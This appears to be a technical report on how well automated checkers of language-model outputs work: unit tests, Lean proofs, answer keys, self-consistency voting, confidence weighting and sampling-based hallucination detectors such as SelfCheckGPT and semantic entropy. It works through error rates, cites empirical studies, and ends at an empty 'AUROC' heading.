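# Verifier models, critic models, guardrail classifiers and self-consistency sampling as checks on LLM outputs

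## What it means to verify an output, and what is used when that is not possible

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to continue whatever text it is given. It can write sound proofs, working programs and accurate summaries, but it can also write incorrect ones in the same confident style. Developers therefore often place automated checks between the model and the people who rely on it. Some checks compare several answers from the model. Others are models built to score an answer, criticise it, or test it against a policy or a source document. These checks matter most when better ones are unavailable because the output has no tests or answer key and no expert has time to read it.

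In this report, the generator is the language model that produces the output, and a checker is any automated procedure that accepts, rejects, scores or comments on that output.

### Where a check sits

Most products wrap the generator in a pipeline, a fixed series of stages that every request passes through. For example, a customer might ask an online shop's assistant whether she can return shoes after 40 days. The system first assembles a prompt from the shop's instructions and her question. A retrieval stage searches the shop's documents and adds passages that look relevant, here the returns policy. The generator writes a reply, a checking stage examines it, and the system releases the reply or acts on it, for instance by issuing a refund.

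A check can run at almost any point in this process. It can screen the customer's message before it reaches the generator, check each step of a long solution during generation, or evaluate finished drafts to accept or reject a single one or select from several. A check just before an action matters most, because a company can correct a bad reply more easily than it can recover a payment.

### Four ways to verify an output, and how they err

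Verifying an output means establishing that it is correct through a test, a proof, a trusted reference or competent human review. The shop has none of these for its reply about the shoes. No unit test or proof applies to the reply, the shop has no answer key for every question a customer might ask, and its staff cannot read each message before it goes out. Where verification is possible, it provides much stronger evidence than any substitute, though it can still give wrong results.

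A unit test runs a piece of code on a chosen input and compares the result with what the code should produce. Researchers have studied such tests most closely on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. An agent (an LLM that can edit files and run commands) writes a patch, which counts as correct if it passes tests that came with the developers' own fix. A programmer who asks a model for new code usually has no such tests, because nobody has solved the problem yet.

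Passing the tests also shows only that the code works on the inputs they try. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a task from the web framework Django in which the code must give a database password to another program that accepts only text. The developers' fix converts the password to text first, but their test tried only passwords that were already text, so 25 patches without the conversion passed. When Yu and colleagues had LLMs write harder tests for the benchmark, 2,184 of the 11,041 patches that had passed the original tests (19.78%) failed.

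Some of those rejections may be mistakes, since an LLM can write a bad test. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, relied more on developers' tests and on reading the code. SWE-bench runs only the test files that the original fix touched. When Wang and colleagues ran all the developers' tests, 7.8% of the passing patches failed. They also inspected a sample of patches that behaved differently from the human fix and, counting only those that were certainly wrong, estimated that about 11% of passing patches are wrong. The two groups studied different agents, so their figures are not exactly comparable, but a fair reading is that between a tenth and a fifth of passing patches are wrong.

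Tests can also reject correct solutions. OpenAI audited 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently, and reported in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) that at least 59.4% had material flaws in the tests or the problem description. In one case, the tests import a function named `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentions, so a correct solution that uses another name fails. A later OpenAI audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimated that about 30% of the tasks in the successor benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, are broken, some because the tests are too strict and some because they let incomplete fixes pass.

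Unit tests can reject correct programs as well as accept wrong ones. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of errors in automatic checkers, finds that tests lean towards accepting wrong programs. It also cautions that counting programs that pass the original tests but fail extended ones can overstate this tendency. On MBPP, a set of short programming exercises, only about half of those programs were found to be wrong on inspection.

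A formal proof checker comes closer to certainty. In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, an author writes the theorem and its proof as code, and a small program called the kernel checks every step. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, stress how narrow the guarantee is: the kernel certifies that the proof establishes the formal statement, and nothing in it certifies that the formal statement matches the problem a person had in mind. The translation can go wrong in small ways. A problem about positive integers may become one about natural numbers, which in Lean include zero. Subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at zero, so that 2 − 3 = 0. One benchmark problem had hypotheses that contradicted each other, and from a contradiction anything follows, so a trivial proof went through. Across five benchmarks and their variants, the audit's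 automatic tools raised 4,833 warnings, 398 of them with a machine-checked certificate of the defect. (Many variants copy one another, so these counts are no error rate.)

Most outputs are not theorems, and even in mathematics a formal proof is often missing. In October 2026 OpenAI published several hundred manuscripts by an unreleased model (*Sharing AI progress in mathematics*). Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, counted 372 problems, with a complete Lean certificate for 42% of the results. They wrote that four days after the release, nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original ones. By then OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found a related mismatch in OpenAI's earlier solution of a case of the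 Navier–Stokes problem, where the Lean code does not correspond to the written paper. Hansen thinks the code does contain a valid solution, but a different one from the paper's.

A checker that has a reference answer only needs to decide whether the output gives the same answer. Reference answers are available for exam questions, benchmarks and training data, but seldom in live use, where users ask because they don't know the answer. The comparison is also difficult to do reliably. Rule-based answer checkers extract the final answer from a response, standardize its notation and compare it with the reference answer using hand-written rules. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested three popular rule-based checkers on a strong open model's answers to questions from four mathematical datasets. Precision, the share of accepted answers that are correct, was at least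 0.99 throughout. Recall, the share of correct answers that the checker accepts, averaged 0.86, 0.92 and 0.93 for the three checkers. One of the rejected correct answers was 45°, which the reference answer gave as π/4.

On general science questions, where answers come in more varied forms, recall fell to between 0.35 and 0.58. It was also lower for stronger generators than for weaker ones, which Huang and colleagues attribute to the harder questions that only the stronger models can solve. The "true" labels behind all these figures came from GPT-4o, another LLM, though it agreed closely with human annotators on 1,000 examples. Accuracy also depends heavily on how a checker is configured. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which four set-ups of widely used checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of rewritten answers that were mathematically identical to the key. The key can also be wrong.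 In the programming benchmark HumanEval, 11% of the reference solutions are incorrect.

The last of the four, the expert reader, can judge almost any kind of output but is the scarcest. OpenAI needed at least six engineers for each of its 138 problems. Three experts had reviewed every candidate problem when OpenAI first assembled the benchmark, but they missed the flaws. Mathematicians may struggle to understand an output as much as to find time to read it. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read OpenAI's paper on one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible.

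Experts also disagree with each other and with their own profession's past decisions. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, asked four maintainers (the people who decide which code enters a project) to review 296 AI-written patches, most of which had passed SWE-bench's tests. The maintainers did not know who had written each patch. According to METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), they would have rejected roughly half of the passing patches, partly for poor style and partly for real faults. That figure is adjusted to account for the same maintainers accepting only 68% of the human patches that their projects had merged. The maintainers also reviewed failing patches for 27 problems and found only one problem where the tests had rejected a valid patch. This differs sharply from OpenAI's 59.4%, most likely because OpenAI audited problems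 that a strong model kept failing, where broken tests should be more common.

### The substitutes

When none of the four is available, developers fall back on checks that need only the output, or the output and some text the system already has. The table lists the main types.

| Check | What it takes in | What it returns | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-consistency | Several answers by one generator to the same question | The most common answer | Is it stable? |
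| Disagreement between free-text samples | Several longer outputs for the same prompt | A measure of how far they conflict | Is it stable? |
| Scoring verifier | A question and an answer, whole or step by step | A number for how likely the answer or step is to be correct | Is it correct? |
| Generative verifier or LLM judge | A question and an answer, often with grading instructions | Written reasoning, then a verdict or score | Is it correct? |
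| Critic model | A task and an output | A description of the output's faults in words | Is it correct, and if not, where is the fault? |
| Guardrail classifier | A prompt or an output, with a stated policy | Allowed or not, often with the kind of violation | Is it allowed? |
| Grounding checker | A statement and a source text | Supported or not, or a score | Is it supported? |

Names for types of verifier vary between papers. In *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling*, Venktesh, Rathee and Anand (2025) call verifiers that score outputs "discriminative". Their other types are generative verifiers, heuristic verifiers, which apply hand-written rules, and symbolic verifiers, which translate reasoning into logic or code. They also separate outcome verifiers, which check the final answer, from process verifiers, which check each step. The only difference between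 an LLM judge and a trained generative verifier is that the judge is a general model prompted for the job, with no special training.

The last column matters more than the names. Suppose the shop's assistant tells the customer that she may return her shoes within 60 days, and gives the same reply nine times out of ten. The reply is stable, allowed because it breaks no content policy, and supported because the retrieved page gives 60 days. But the page is last year's and the limit is now 30 days, so the reply is false. All three checks worked as designed, but none of them tests whether a reply is correct. A scoring verifier or a judge does assess correctness, but it has to rely on what it learned in training, which may well include the same mistakes the generator learned.

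### Two error rates and one count

Any checker that accepts or rejects outputs can make two kinds of error: accepting a bad output (a false acceptance) and rejecting a good one (a false rejection). The false acceptance rate is the share of all bad outputs that the checker accepts, and the false rejection rate is the share of all good outputs that it rejects. The rule-based checkers' recall of 0.86 to 0.93 therefore means a false rejection rate of 7% to 14%.

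The term "false positive" has opposite meanings in papers on verifiers and papers on guardrails. Gupta and Joshi, in line with other work on verifiers, use it for a wrong answer that the checker accepts, since "positive" there means "judged correct". In guardrail papers "positive" means "judged a violation", so a false positive is a harmless output that the classifier blocked. A low false-positive rate therefore means that few wrong answers get past a verifier, or that a guardrail seldom blocks harmless outputs.

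To see how the rates combine, suppose a generator produces 1,000 outputs, 700 of them correct, and a checker accepts 90% of the correct outputs and 30% of the wrong ones.

| | Correct | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 630 | 90 | 720 |
| Blocked | 70 | 210 | 280 |
| Total | 700 | 300 | 1,000 |

Of the 720 outputs that pass, 90 are wrong, or 12.5%. The precision of acceptance, the share of accepted outputs that are correct, is therefore 87.5%. The checker has cut the share of wrong outputs from 30% to 12.5%, but it has also blocked 70 correct ones. If the system generates replacements for the 280 blocked outputs, each new attempt may produce a wrong output that passes.

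The same calculation is shorter with odds. Before the check, the odds that an output is correct are 7 to 3. Acceptance multiplies those odds by the acceptance rate for correct outputs divided by the rate for wrong ones, here 0.9 / 0.3 = 3, which gives 7 to 1, or one wrong output in eight. If the same checker is used with a weaker generator that is right only 300 times in 1,000, the odds start at 3 to 7 and end at 9 to 7, so almost 44% of accepted outputs are wrong. A precision figure therefore applies only to a specific pair of checker and generator.

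The rule-based answer checkers' precision of 0.99 was also measured on a strong model's answers, few of which were wrong, so it does not prove that the checkers catch wrong answers well. Gupta and Joshi report better evidence from MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, where a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of the correct answers and accepted none of the wrong ones. In the same study, an LLM verifier rejected 16.2% of the correct answers and accepted 33.6% of the wrong ones, slightly worse on both counts than the imaginary checker above.

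## Self-consistency: taking a vote among repeated answers

A language model can give a different answer each time it is asked the same question. It writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each position it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A system can always take the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding, or draw one at random according to the probabilities. Raising a setting called temperature gives unlikely tokens a better chance of being drawn, and setting it to zero gives greedy decoding. Self-consistency uses the variation between answers as a check. The system asks the model the same question several times and returns the most common answer.

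### The procedure

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, introduced the method for models that a prompt has told to reason in writing before they answer (chain-of-thought prompting). It has three steps:

1. Prompt the model to reason step by step and to finish with a short answer in a fixed form, such as "The answer is 25".
2. Sample N complete responses independently, at a temperature above zero, and extract the final answer from each.
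3. Count the answers and return the most common one.

If the extracted answers are a₁, a₂, …, a_N, the method returns

â = argmaxₐ Σᵢ 1(aᵢ = a)

where 1(aᵢ = a) equals 1 if sample i gave the answer a and 0 if it did not. The reasoning itself plays no part in the count. One of the paper's examples is a cyclist on a 60-mile trip who stops after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end, and the question is how far apart the stops are. With greedy decoding the model subtracted only the first 20 miles and answered 40. One sampled response computed 60 − 20 − 15, another placed the second stop at mile 45 and subtracted 20, and both count as votes for 25.

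On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, Google's PaLM-540B went from 56.5% correct with greedy decoding to 74.4% with a vote over 40 samples. Gains were smaller on some other tests, such as 3.5 points on a set of hard school science questions. PaLM dates from 2022, and current models get far more right at the first attempt, so its gain on GSM8K doesn't show how much voting adds today. The method spread widely, partly because it needs no training, labelled data or second model.

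Voting needs short answers that a program can compare, such as a number, an option letter, or a yes or no. The online shop could take a vote on whether a customer is entitled to a refund, but five differently worded replies to her would get one vote each. Even short answers need to be put in a standard form first, because the rule-based checkers that failed to match 45° with π/4 would split the votes for one answer between two. For longer text, a system first needs a way to decide whether two passages agree in meaning.

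### When the most common answer is the right one

Wang and colleagues expected voting to work because different sound chains of reasoning tend to reach the same answer and faulty ones go wrong in different ways, but whether this is true depends on the question.

Suppose a model answers a question correctly 40% of the time and spreads its errors over six wrong answers at 10% each. The right answer is the most common one, so a vote over enough samples will nearly always return it. On another question the model is again right 40% of the time, but one wrong answer attracts 50% of the samples and a second wrong answer the remaining 10%. A vote then tends to return the more common wrong answer, and taking more samples makes this more likely. The table gives the chance that the vote is right, with ties broken at random.

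| Samples | Errors scattered | One wrong answer at 50% | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 5 | 60% | 39% | 49% |
| 40 | 99% | 25% | 62% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 14% | 57% |

With enough samples, the vote returns the answer the model produces most often. This removes errors caused by an unlucky draw, but if the most frequent answer is wrong, the vote will consistently return it.

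The last column shows what accuracy would be on a test made up equally of both kinds of question. It first rises, as the vote quickly comes to answer the questions with scattered errors correctly, and then falls towards 50% as the vote slowly comes to answer the others wrongly. Chen and colleagues (2024) found such a rise and fall in practice and attributed it to the mix of easy and hard questions within a task, according to *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026). A developer who sees steady improvement across 5, 10 and 20 samples therefore can't assume that 100 will be better still.

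### Hard questions and small models

Bahuguna measured how often voting lowers accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics. Each question has four options, and the wrong ones were written to be plausible, so a model may favour a wrong answer. For each question, Bahuguna drew 64 samples from each of two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, and compared the expected accuracy of a 64-sample vote with that of a single sample. Voting lowered accuracy on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama. Average accuracy nevertheless rose slightly, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama.

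Both can be true because most of the losses are small and a few gains are very large. If the right answer to a question appears in 10% of samples and a wrong one dominates, voting lowers accuracy on that question by at most 10 points. If the right answer appears in 35% of samples and the wrong answers vary widely, voting raises accuracy by up to 65 points. The largest gain Bahuguna observed was about 70 points.

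The harm rate is less alarming than it sounds because it mostly reflects that the questions were too hard for these models. Voting hurts on almost any question where the model sometimes finds the right answer but prefers another, so the rate is close to the share of questions that the vote gets wrong, which was 63% for Qwen and 69% for Llama. Someone who only wants as many correct answers as possible would still use voting.

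Bahuguna ran a more useful test, of whether a system can tell in advance which questions to vote on. A router that knew the answers and chose the best number of samples for each question would have reached 48.6% accuracy with Qwen. Part of that figure is luck in the particular samples, and Bahuguna puts the realistic gain over a single sample at 10 to 12 points. Without the answers, the obvious rule is to draw eight samples, accept the most common answer if at least three quarters agree, and otherwise vote over 64. This rule reached 36.8%, against 36.9% for always voting over 64. It used 37% fewer samples but recovered none of the lost accuracy.

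Bahuguna registered the main predictions before examining 151 of the questions, and the predictions held, so the result is unlikely to come from searching the data for a pattern. It is less clear how far the result generalises. Llama's 27.3% is barely above the 25% that guessing would give. Both models have only 7 to 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and neither is a reasoning model. Reasoning models are trained to write a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Bahuguna tried to include three of them, but could not get comparable answers through paid online services on a small budget.

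### Reasoning models make fewer errors and repeat them more

Reasoning models usually differ from other models in ways besides reasoning, such as size and training data, so comparing the two cannot isolate the effect of reasoning. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) avoids this problem by using Alibaba's Qwen3 models, which can run with reasoning switched on or off on the same weights. The study compared the two modes at two sizes, 8 and 32 billion parameters, on three mathematics benchmarks and two multiple-choice ones. It also included four other models for comparison and drew eight samples per question, for a total of 74,944 samples.

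To measure whether errors scatter or pile up, Althoubi used a collision index, the probability that two wrong answers drawn at random from the samples for one question are the same:

C = Σₐ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / (n(n − 1))

Here n is the number of wrong samples and nₐ is the number that gave wrong answer a. Suppose six of the eight samples are wrong, and four give 12, one gives 15 and one gives 20. The index is then (4 × 3) / (6 × 5) = 0.4. It would be 1 if all six matched and 0 if all six differed.

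Switching reasoning on raised the average index in all ten comparisons (two sizes on five benchmarks), by a median of 0.133. For the 8-billion-parameter model, it rose from 0.379 to 0.509 on MATH-500, the set of competition problems, and from 0.650 to 0.771 on GPQA Diamond. Because a model gets fewer questions wrong with reasoning on, the two averages cover different questions, and the ones it still misses might be those with a tempting wrong answer. Althoubi therefore repeated the comparison on questions where both modes produced at least two errors. The index rose in all nine cases with enough data. However, the comparisons cover only two models, and many of the individual differences are uncertain.

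By itself, this should make voting less useful for reasoning models. Reasoning also reduces the number of questions on which the spread of errors matters, because when most samples are right, the vote is right almost regardless of how the wrong answers are spread. On average, fewer than half the samples were correct on 36.9% of questions with reasoning off and 13.6% with it on.

The two effects roughly cancelled. On MATH-500, a vote over eight samples removed about a quarter of single-sample errors for both reasoning and non-reasoning models. The gain was 1.1 points for reasoning models and 3.5 for the others, because the reasoning models had fewer errors to remove. On the difficult questions alone, the vote found the right answer 9.8% of the time for reasoning models and 14.4% for the others. The lower rate for reasoning models is consistent with piled-up errors hurting the vote, but the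 difference could be due to chance.

Althoubi also uses the piling-up of errors to explain why agreement was such a poor guide in Bahuguna's experiment. That can't be the full explanation, since neither of Bahuguna's models was a reasoning model. A wrong answer can evidently become a model's most frequent one without special training to reason.

Results on frontier models are similar. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, gave 1,037 questions from past US law-school admission tests to models including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Single answers from these three were right 98% to 99% of the time. A vote over five samples added less than two percentage points, and when a model was wrong, it usually gave the same wrong answer all five times. Bahuguna cites a related result by Zhang and colleagues (2026) for GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, which answered about nine in ten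 financial questions correctly. Of their errors, 60% had a consistency score of 0.8 or more. The score measured whether the answer stayed the same when the question was reworded, which is slightly different from sampling the same prompt again.

Voting therefore helps less when a weak model answers hard questions, because its most common answer is often wrong, and when a strong model answers easy questions, because it makes few errors and repeats most of them across samples. It should help most between these cases, where the model's most common answer is usually right but it often makes mistakes in its reasoning.

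### How far to trust agreement

Many systems also use the share of samples that agree. If 90% agree, the system accepts the answer, and if only 40% do, it passes the question to a person or a more expensive model. Wang and colleagues suggested this use in 2022, after they found that agreement and accuracy rose together on GSM8K.

The link between agreement and accuracy is much weaker on harder questions. In Bahuguna's highest-agreement group, where at least three quarters of the samples agreed, the vote was right on 52.5% of questions for Qwen and 28.6% for Llama. Llama's accuracy was slightly higher, at 30.4%, in the lowest-agreement group. Its highest-agreement group has only 35 questions, so the order of the two groups means little, but there is no sign that Llama's vote was more accurate when more samples agreed.

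In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) tested whether agreement among repeated answers indicates correctness. The study used 265,000 sampled answers from OpenAI's gpt-4.1 family, 50 per question, to questions from GPQA Diamond and AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers. Agreement correlated with correctness in every combination of model, prompt and benchmark, but never strongly. On GPQA Diamond, gpt-4.1 reached at least 80% agreement in 77% of cases and was wrong in 48% of those. Answers from the smaller gpt-4.1-mini agreed less often but were slightly more accurate overall.

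The odds calculation for checkers also applies here, because "accept if agreement is high" is a checker. The table shows how often the vote was right on GPQA Diamond, both overall and among high-agreement answers. The last column divides the odds of being right among high-agreement answers by the overall odds. A value of 1 would mean that high agreement carries no information about whether the vote is right. The imaginary checker that accepted 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones scored 3.

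| Model | Source | Right overall | Right at high agreement | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Bahuguna | 36.9% | 52.5% | 1.9 |
| Llama-3-8B | Bahuguna | 31.3% | 28.6% | 0.9 |
| gpt-4.1-mini, no request to reason | Ding | 52% | 61% | 1.4 |
| gpt-4.1-mini, asked to reason step by step | Ding | 58% | 72% | 1.9 |
| gpt-4.1, no request to reason | Ding | 48% | 52% | 1.2 |

Ding's figures call for caution because the data came from 53 members of a graduate course who wrote their own prompts and may have shared code, and nobody recorded which version of each model they used. Ding later repeated the comparison on 48 questions with known versions. gpt-4.1's answers again agreed with one another more than gpt-4.1-mini's did, at identical accuracy, but the sample was too small to establish that gpt-4.1's agreement was less informative. Some GPQA questions may also have a wrong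 answer key, in which case a correct consensus would be scored as a confident error.

For self-consistency, the main limitation of the 48% figure is that gpt-4.1 was not told to reason step by step, and the method was designed for answers that follow written reasoning. When the course members asked gpt-4.1-mini to reason, the share of its high-agreement answers that were wrong fell from 39% to 28%. The 48% is therefore a poor estimate for self-consistency as Wang and colleagues described it, although even 28% would be far too high to accept such answers automatically.

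A small test on newer models gave a similar result. Ding drew ten samples for each of 48 GPQA questions from three Claude models. Claude Opus 4.7 reached 80% agreement on 88% of the questions and was wrong on 36% of those, while the mid-sized Claude Sonnet 4.6 was wrong on 20% of its high-agreement answers. The ranking of these two models is very uncertain because the test used so few questions and did not control temperature.

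Some of the agreement on multiple-choice questions comes from the position of the options rather than their content. Ding shuffled the options of 48 questions and asked again. The majority answer kept the same content across the different orders for only 56% of the questions with gpt-4.1 and 35% with gpt-4.1-mini. Both models also chose option D too rarely, regardless of its text. Fifty samples in one fixed order will all share such a bias, so they can agree for a reason unrelated to which answer is correct. Shuffling the options between samples is an easy remedy, because a preference for one position then spreads the votes across different answers.

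In *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026; not the group that studied financial questions) asked how much of the agreement on wrong answers a model's simple preference for certain wrong answers could explain. For each question in Ding's data, they used some of the runs to estimate how often the model gives each wrong answer. They then simulated independent draws from that distribution and compared the resulting agreement with that in the remaining runs. The simulation reproduced 81% to 93% of the agreement on GPQA Diamond and 59% to 78% on AIME. On five openly available models that they sampled themselves, it reproduced nearly all of it.

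Those samples therefore behaved much like independent draws from a fixed, lopsided distribution, as in the example with one wrong answer at 50%. Fifty samples estimate the model's preference precisely but give no evidence about whether it is right. What remains unexplained in Ding's data may come from the many different prompts, since letting the preference vary from run to run more than accounted for it.

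Agreement seems to separate right answers from wrong ones much better on problems that a model can mostly solve. Althoubi measured this as the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has more agreement behind it than a randomly chosen wrong one, so a useless signal scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. For the Qwen3 models, agreement scored between 0.92 and 0.96 on MATH-500, and between 0.81 and 0.89 on the other four benchmarks combined.

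Multiple-choice questions also limit how well any such signal can work, because a lucky guess looks the same as a right answer the model knew. On GPQA Diamond, Google's Gemma-3-12B scored only 0.605. Althoubi calculates that about half of its correct answers were lucky guesses, and that no signal drawn from the model's own output could have scored above 0.735. GPQA is therefore an especially harsh test, and the weak results of Bahuguna and Ding should not be extended to open-ended mathematics. A developer who wants to accept answers based on agreement has to measure how often high-agreement answers are right on similar questions with known answers.

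### Weighting votes by confidence

A plain vote counts every sample equally, though a model may be surer of some answers than of others. Votes can instead be weighted by a measure of confidence, such as the probability of the whole response, the probability of the answer token, or the length of the reasoning. When Wang and colleagues weighted each vote by the probability that PaLM gave to the response, corrected for length, accuracy on GSM8K was 74.1%, against 74.4% for the plain vote. Without the correction it was 59.9%, since every extra token lowers a response's total probability.

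Althoubi tested seven weighting methods on eight models (counting Qwen3 with and without reasoning separately) and five benchmarks, a total of 280 combinations. None beat the plain vote after correction for the number of tests. Without the correction, five reached the usual threshold for significance, fewer than the roughly 14 expected by chance. Weighted and plain votes gave equivalent results in 98.5% of comparisons, and where they differed, the weighted vote was right 56.3% of the time. In the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3, one of the weighting signals, a high probability for the answer token, pointed towards a correct answer with reasoning off but a wrong one with reasoning on.

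Such weights fail even though the signals carry information. In *When are likely answers right?*, Zenn and Geiping (2026) compared response probability with correctness on six benchmarks. Across different questions, responses with higher probability were often more likely to be correct, but among several answers to the same question there was no consistent relation. A model's answers may have higher probabilities on easy questions than on hard ones, which helps a system decide which questions to pass on to a person. The probabilities are of little help in a vote, which is between answers to the same question.

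Bahuguna found the same split in the probability that Qwen2.5-7B gave to the answer letter itself. Across all questions, right answers had very high confidence somewhat more often than wrong ones did, but within a question the difference disappeared. Even in samples that went against the majority, the model typically gave its chosen letter odds of at least 780 million to one over the next best. Bahuguna interprets this to mean that the reasoning has already determined the answer by the time the model writes the letter, so the letter's probability shows only that the model is following its own argument.

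The evidence against weighting votes is not conclusive. Althoubi did not test methods that discard low-confidence samples before the vote. Taubenfeld and colleagues (2025), who developed a confidence-weighted form of self-consistency, did find signals that distinguish better from worse answers to the same question, as Bahuguna acknowledges. Iwase and colleagues (2026), whom Bahuguna also cites, cut reasoning chains short and had the model finish them again. In all 20 combinations of model and benchmark they tried, the model returned to its original answer more often when the original chain was correct than when it was wrong. This method uses the reasoning instead of the final token, but it requires even more sampling. Weights can also come from a separate model trained to score answers, whose scores need not reflect the generator's confidence.

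### What extra samples cost

A vote over N samples uses about N times as many tokens as one answer, and the operator pays for all of them. The samples can run in parallel, so the user need not wait N times as long. Wang and colleagues recommended starting with 5 or 10 samples, which give most of the gain.

With a strong model, self-consistency uses many extra tokens for each error it corrects. *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (Loo, 2025) measured this for Google's Gemini 2.5 models, using another model to pick the most consistent answer instead of strictly counting votes. On MATH-500, Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 98% of the time with one sample, 99.2% with three and 99.6% with 15, which took about 15 times as many tokens as one sample. The lighter Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite gained 0.4 points on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several documents, while using about 20 times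 as many tokens.

Loo concludes that voting should be reserved for problems a model cannot reliably solve in one pass. But taking three samples cut Pro's error rate from 2% to 0.8%, which is hardly worth three times the cost for a chat reply but may well be for a decision to issue a payment. Flash-Lite's accuracy on MATH-500 fell slightly beyond 15 samples, and Loo takes this as a sign that extra samples can do harm. The drop could as easily be noise, since the test used 250 questions and had a model choose the answer.

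A system can reduce the cost of sampling by stopping once the answers have converged, as in Adaptive-Consistency (Aggarwal and colleagues, 2023). Loo reports that this reduced the number of samples by a factor of up to 7.9 with a loss in accuracy of less than 0.1%. When Ding simulated a similar rule on the gpt-4.1 data, it needed 19.8 samples on average instead of 50 and made the same number of errors. Early stopping also reaches the vote's wrong answers with fewer samples. When every sample repeats the same mistake, the rule stops at the first opportunity.

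Another way to save money is to start with a cheap model and pass a question to a more expensive one only when the samples disagree. Ding simulated this with the three sizes of gpt-4.1. The best version got 36% of the GPQA questions right, while using the mid-sized model for everything got 40%. Low agreement identified hard questions, but the largest model was no better at them than the mid-sized one, so passing them up to it added cost without improving accuracy.

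## Using disagreement between samples to detect errors in free text

A system cannot take a vote over whole paragraphs. If it samples a short biography of a minor scientist ten times, no two texts will be identical, so there is no most common one to return. The texts will agree on some facts and disagree on others. For example, eight may give the same birthplace while the ten name six different universities between them. A text with the right birthplace may also have the wrong university.

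Repeated samples can still show which statements to doubt. The system keeps one output and compares it with the others to find statements that change from sample to sample. It can then remove those statements, look them up or warn the user.

### Comparing each sentence with other samples

*SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) is based on the idea that a model tends to repeat facts it has learned, while details it invents vary between samples. The method generates the text to be checked at temperature 0, samples 20 more texts from the same prompt at temperature 1, and compares each sentence of the first text with every sample.

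They tried five ways of making the comparison. In the most accurate one, an LLM reads a sample and answers whether it supports the sentence. The sentence's score is

S = (1/N) Σₙ xₙ

where xₙ is 0 if sample n supports the sentence, 1 if it does not, and 0.5 if the LLM gives no clear answer. A sentence that 5 of the 20 samples support and 15 do not scores 0.75. A cheaper version uses a natural language inference (NLI) model, a small classifier that decides whether one text entails another (implies that it is true), contradicts it or does neither. The score is then the average probability of a contradiction.

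For the test, GPT-3 wrote 238 passages in the style of Wikipedia, and annotators judged 73% of the 1,908 sentences wholly or partly wrong. Manakul and colleagues measured roughly what share of flagged sentences were wrong, averaged over stricter and looser flagging thresholds. Random flagging scored 73.0, the LLM version 93.4 and the NLI version 92.5. The best score using GPT-3's own token probabilities was 87.5.

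Current models write far fewer false sentences, so a harder version of the test is more relevant. In that version, the detector had to find wholly wrong sentences in passages that were not entirely invented. The LLM version of the detector scored 53.2, compared with 29.7 for random flagging. The score rose to 65.3 when the first paragraph of the real Wikipedia article replaced the samples, so a trusted source is the better comparison where one exists.

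The method can also flag true statements. A correct detail looks made up if most samples happen to leave it out.

### Semantic entropy

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, reduced the variation between samples to a single number per question. Entropy measures how widely a distribution is spread, and it is zero when one outcome has all the probability. Computed over exact wordings, it would treat "Paris" and "It's Paris" as different answers. Farquhar and colleagues therefore group answers by meaning first:

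1. Sample M answers to the question (they used ten).
2. Put two answers in the same group if each entails the other, given the question. An LLM makes this judgement.
3. Compute the entropy of the groups.

The formula is

SE = −Σ_c p_c ln p_c

where p_c is the share of the answers that fall in group c. If the system can read the model's token probabilities, it can use the probability of the answers in each group instead of counting them. The two versions performed similarly.

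Suppose ten answers fall into groups of 7, 2 and 1 by meaning. The semantic entropy is 0.7 × 0.357 + 0.2 × 1.609 + 0.1 × 2.303, or about 0.80 nats (the unit of entropy with natural logarithms). Ten answers that all differ in meaning would give 2.30, the highest possible value. Ten equivalent answers give 0, whether they are right or wrong. In the shop example, where nine of ten replies gave the outdated limit of 60 days, the entropy would be only 0.33 if the tenth reply gave another limit.

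The result depends on how finely the LLM separates meanings. Asked when a British broadcaster launched its digital service, Llama 2 sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The method put these answers in different groups and so wrongly flagged a correct answer.

For longer texts, the system first splits the text into single claims. An LLM writes questions that each claim would answer, and the generator answers each question three more times. The system computes the entropy of those answers together with the original claim, then averages it over the claim's questions. Asking about each fact directly solves the problem of samples that omit a detail, but it requires many more model calls. Farquhar and colleagues tested this on 150 claims from 21 biographies by GPT-4. With about seven claims per biography, even one question per claim requires about 21 extra answers for each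 biography.

### AUROC

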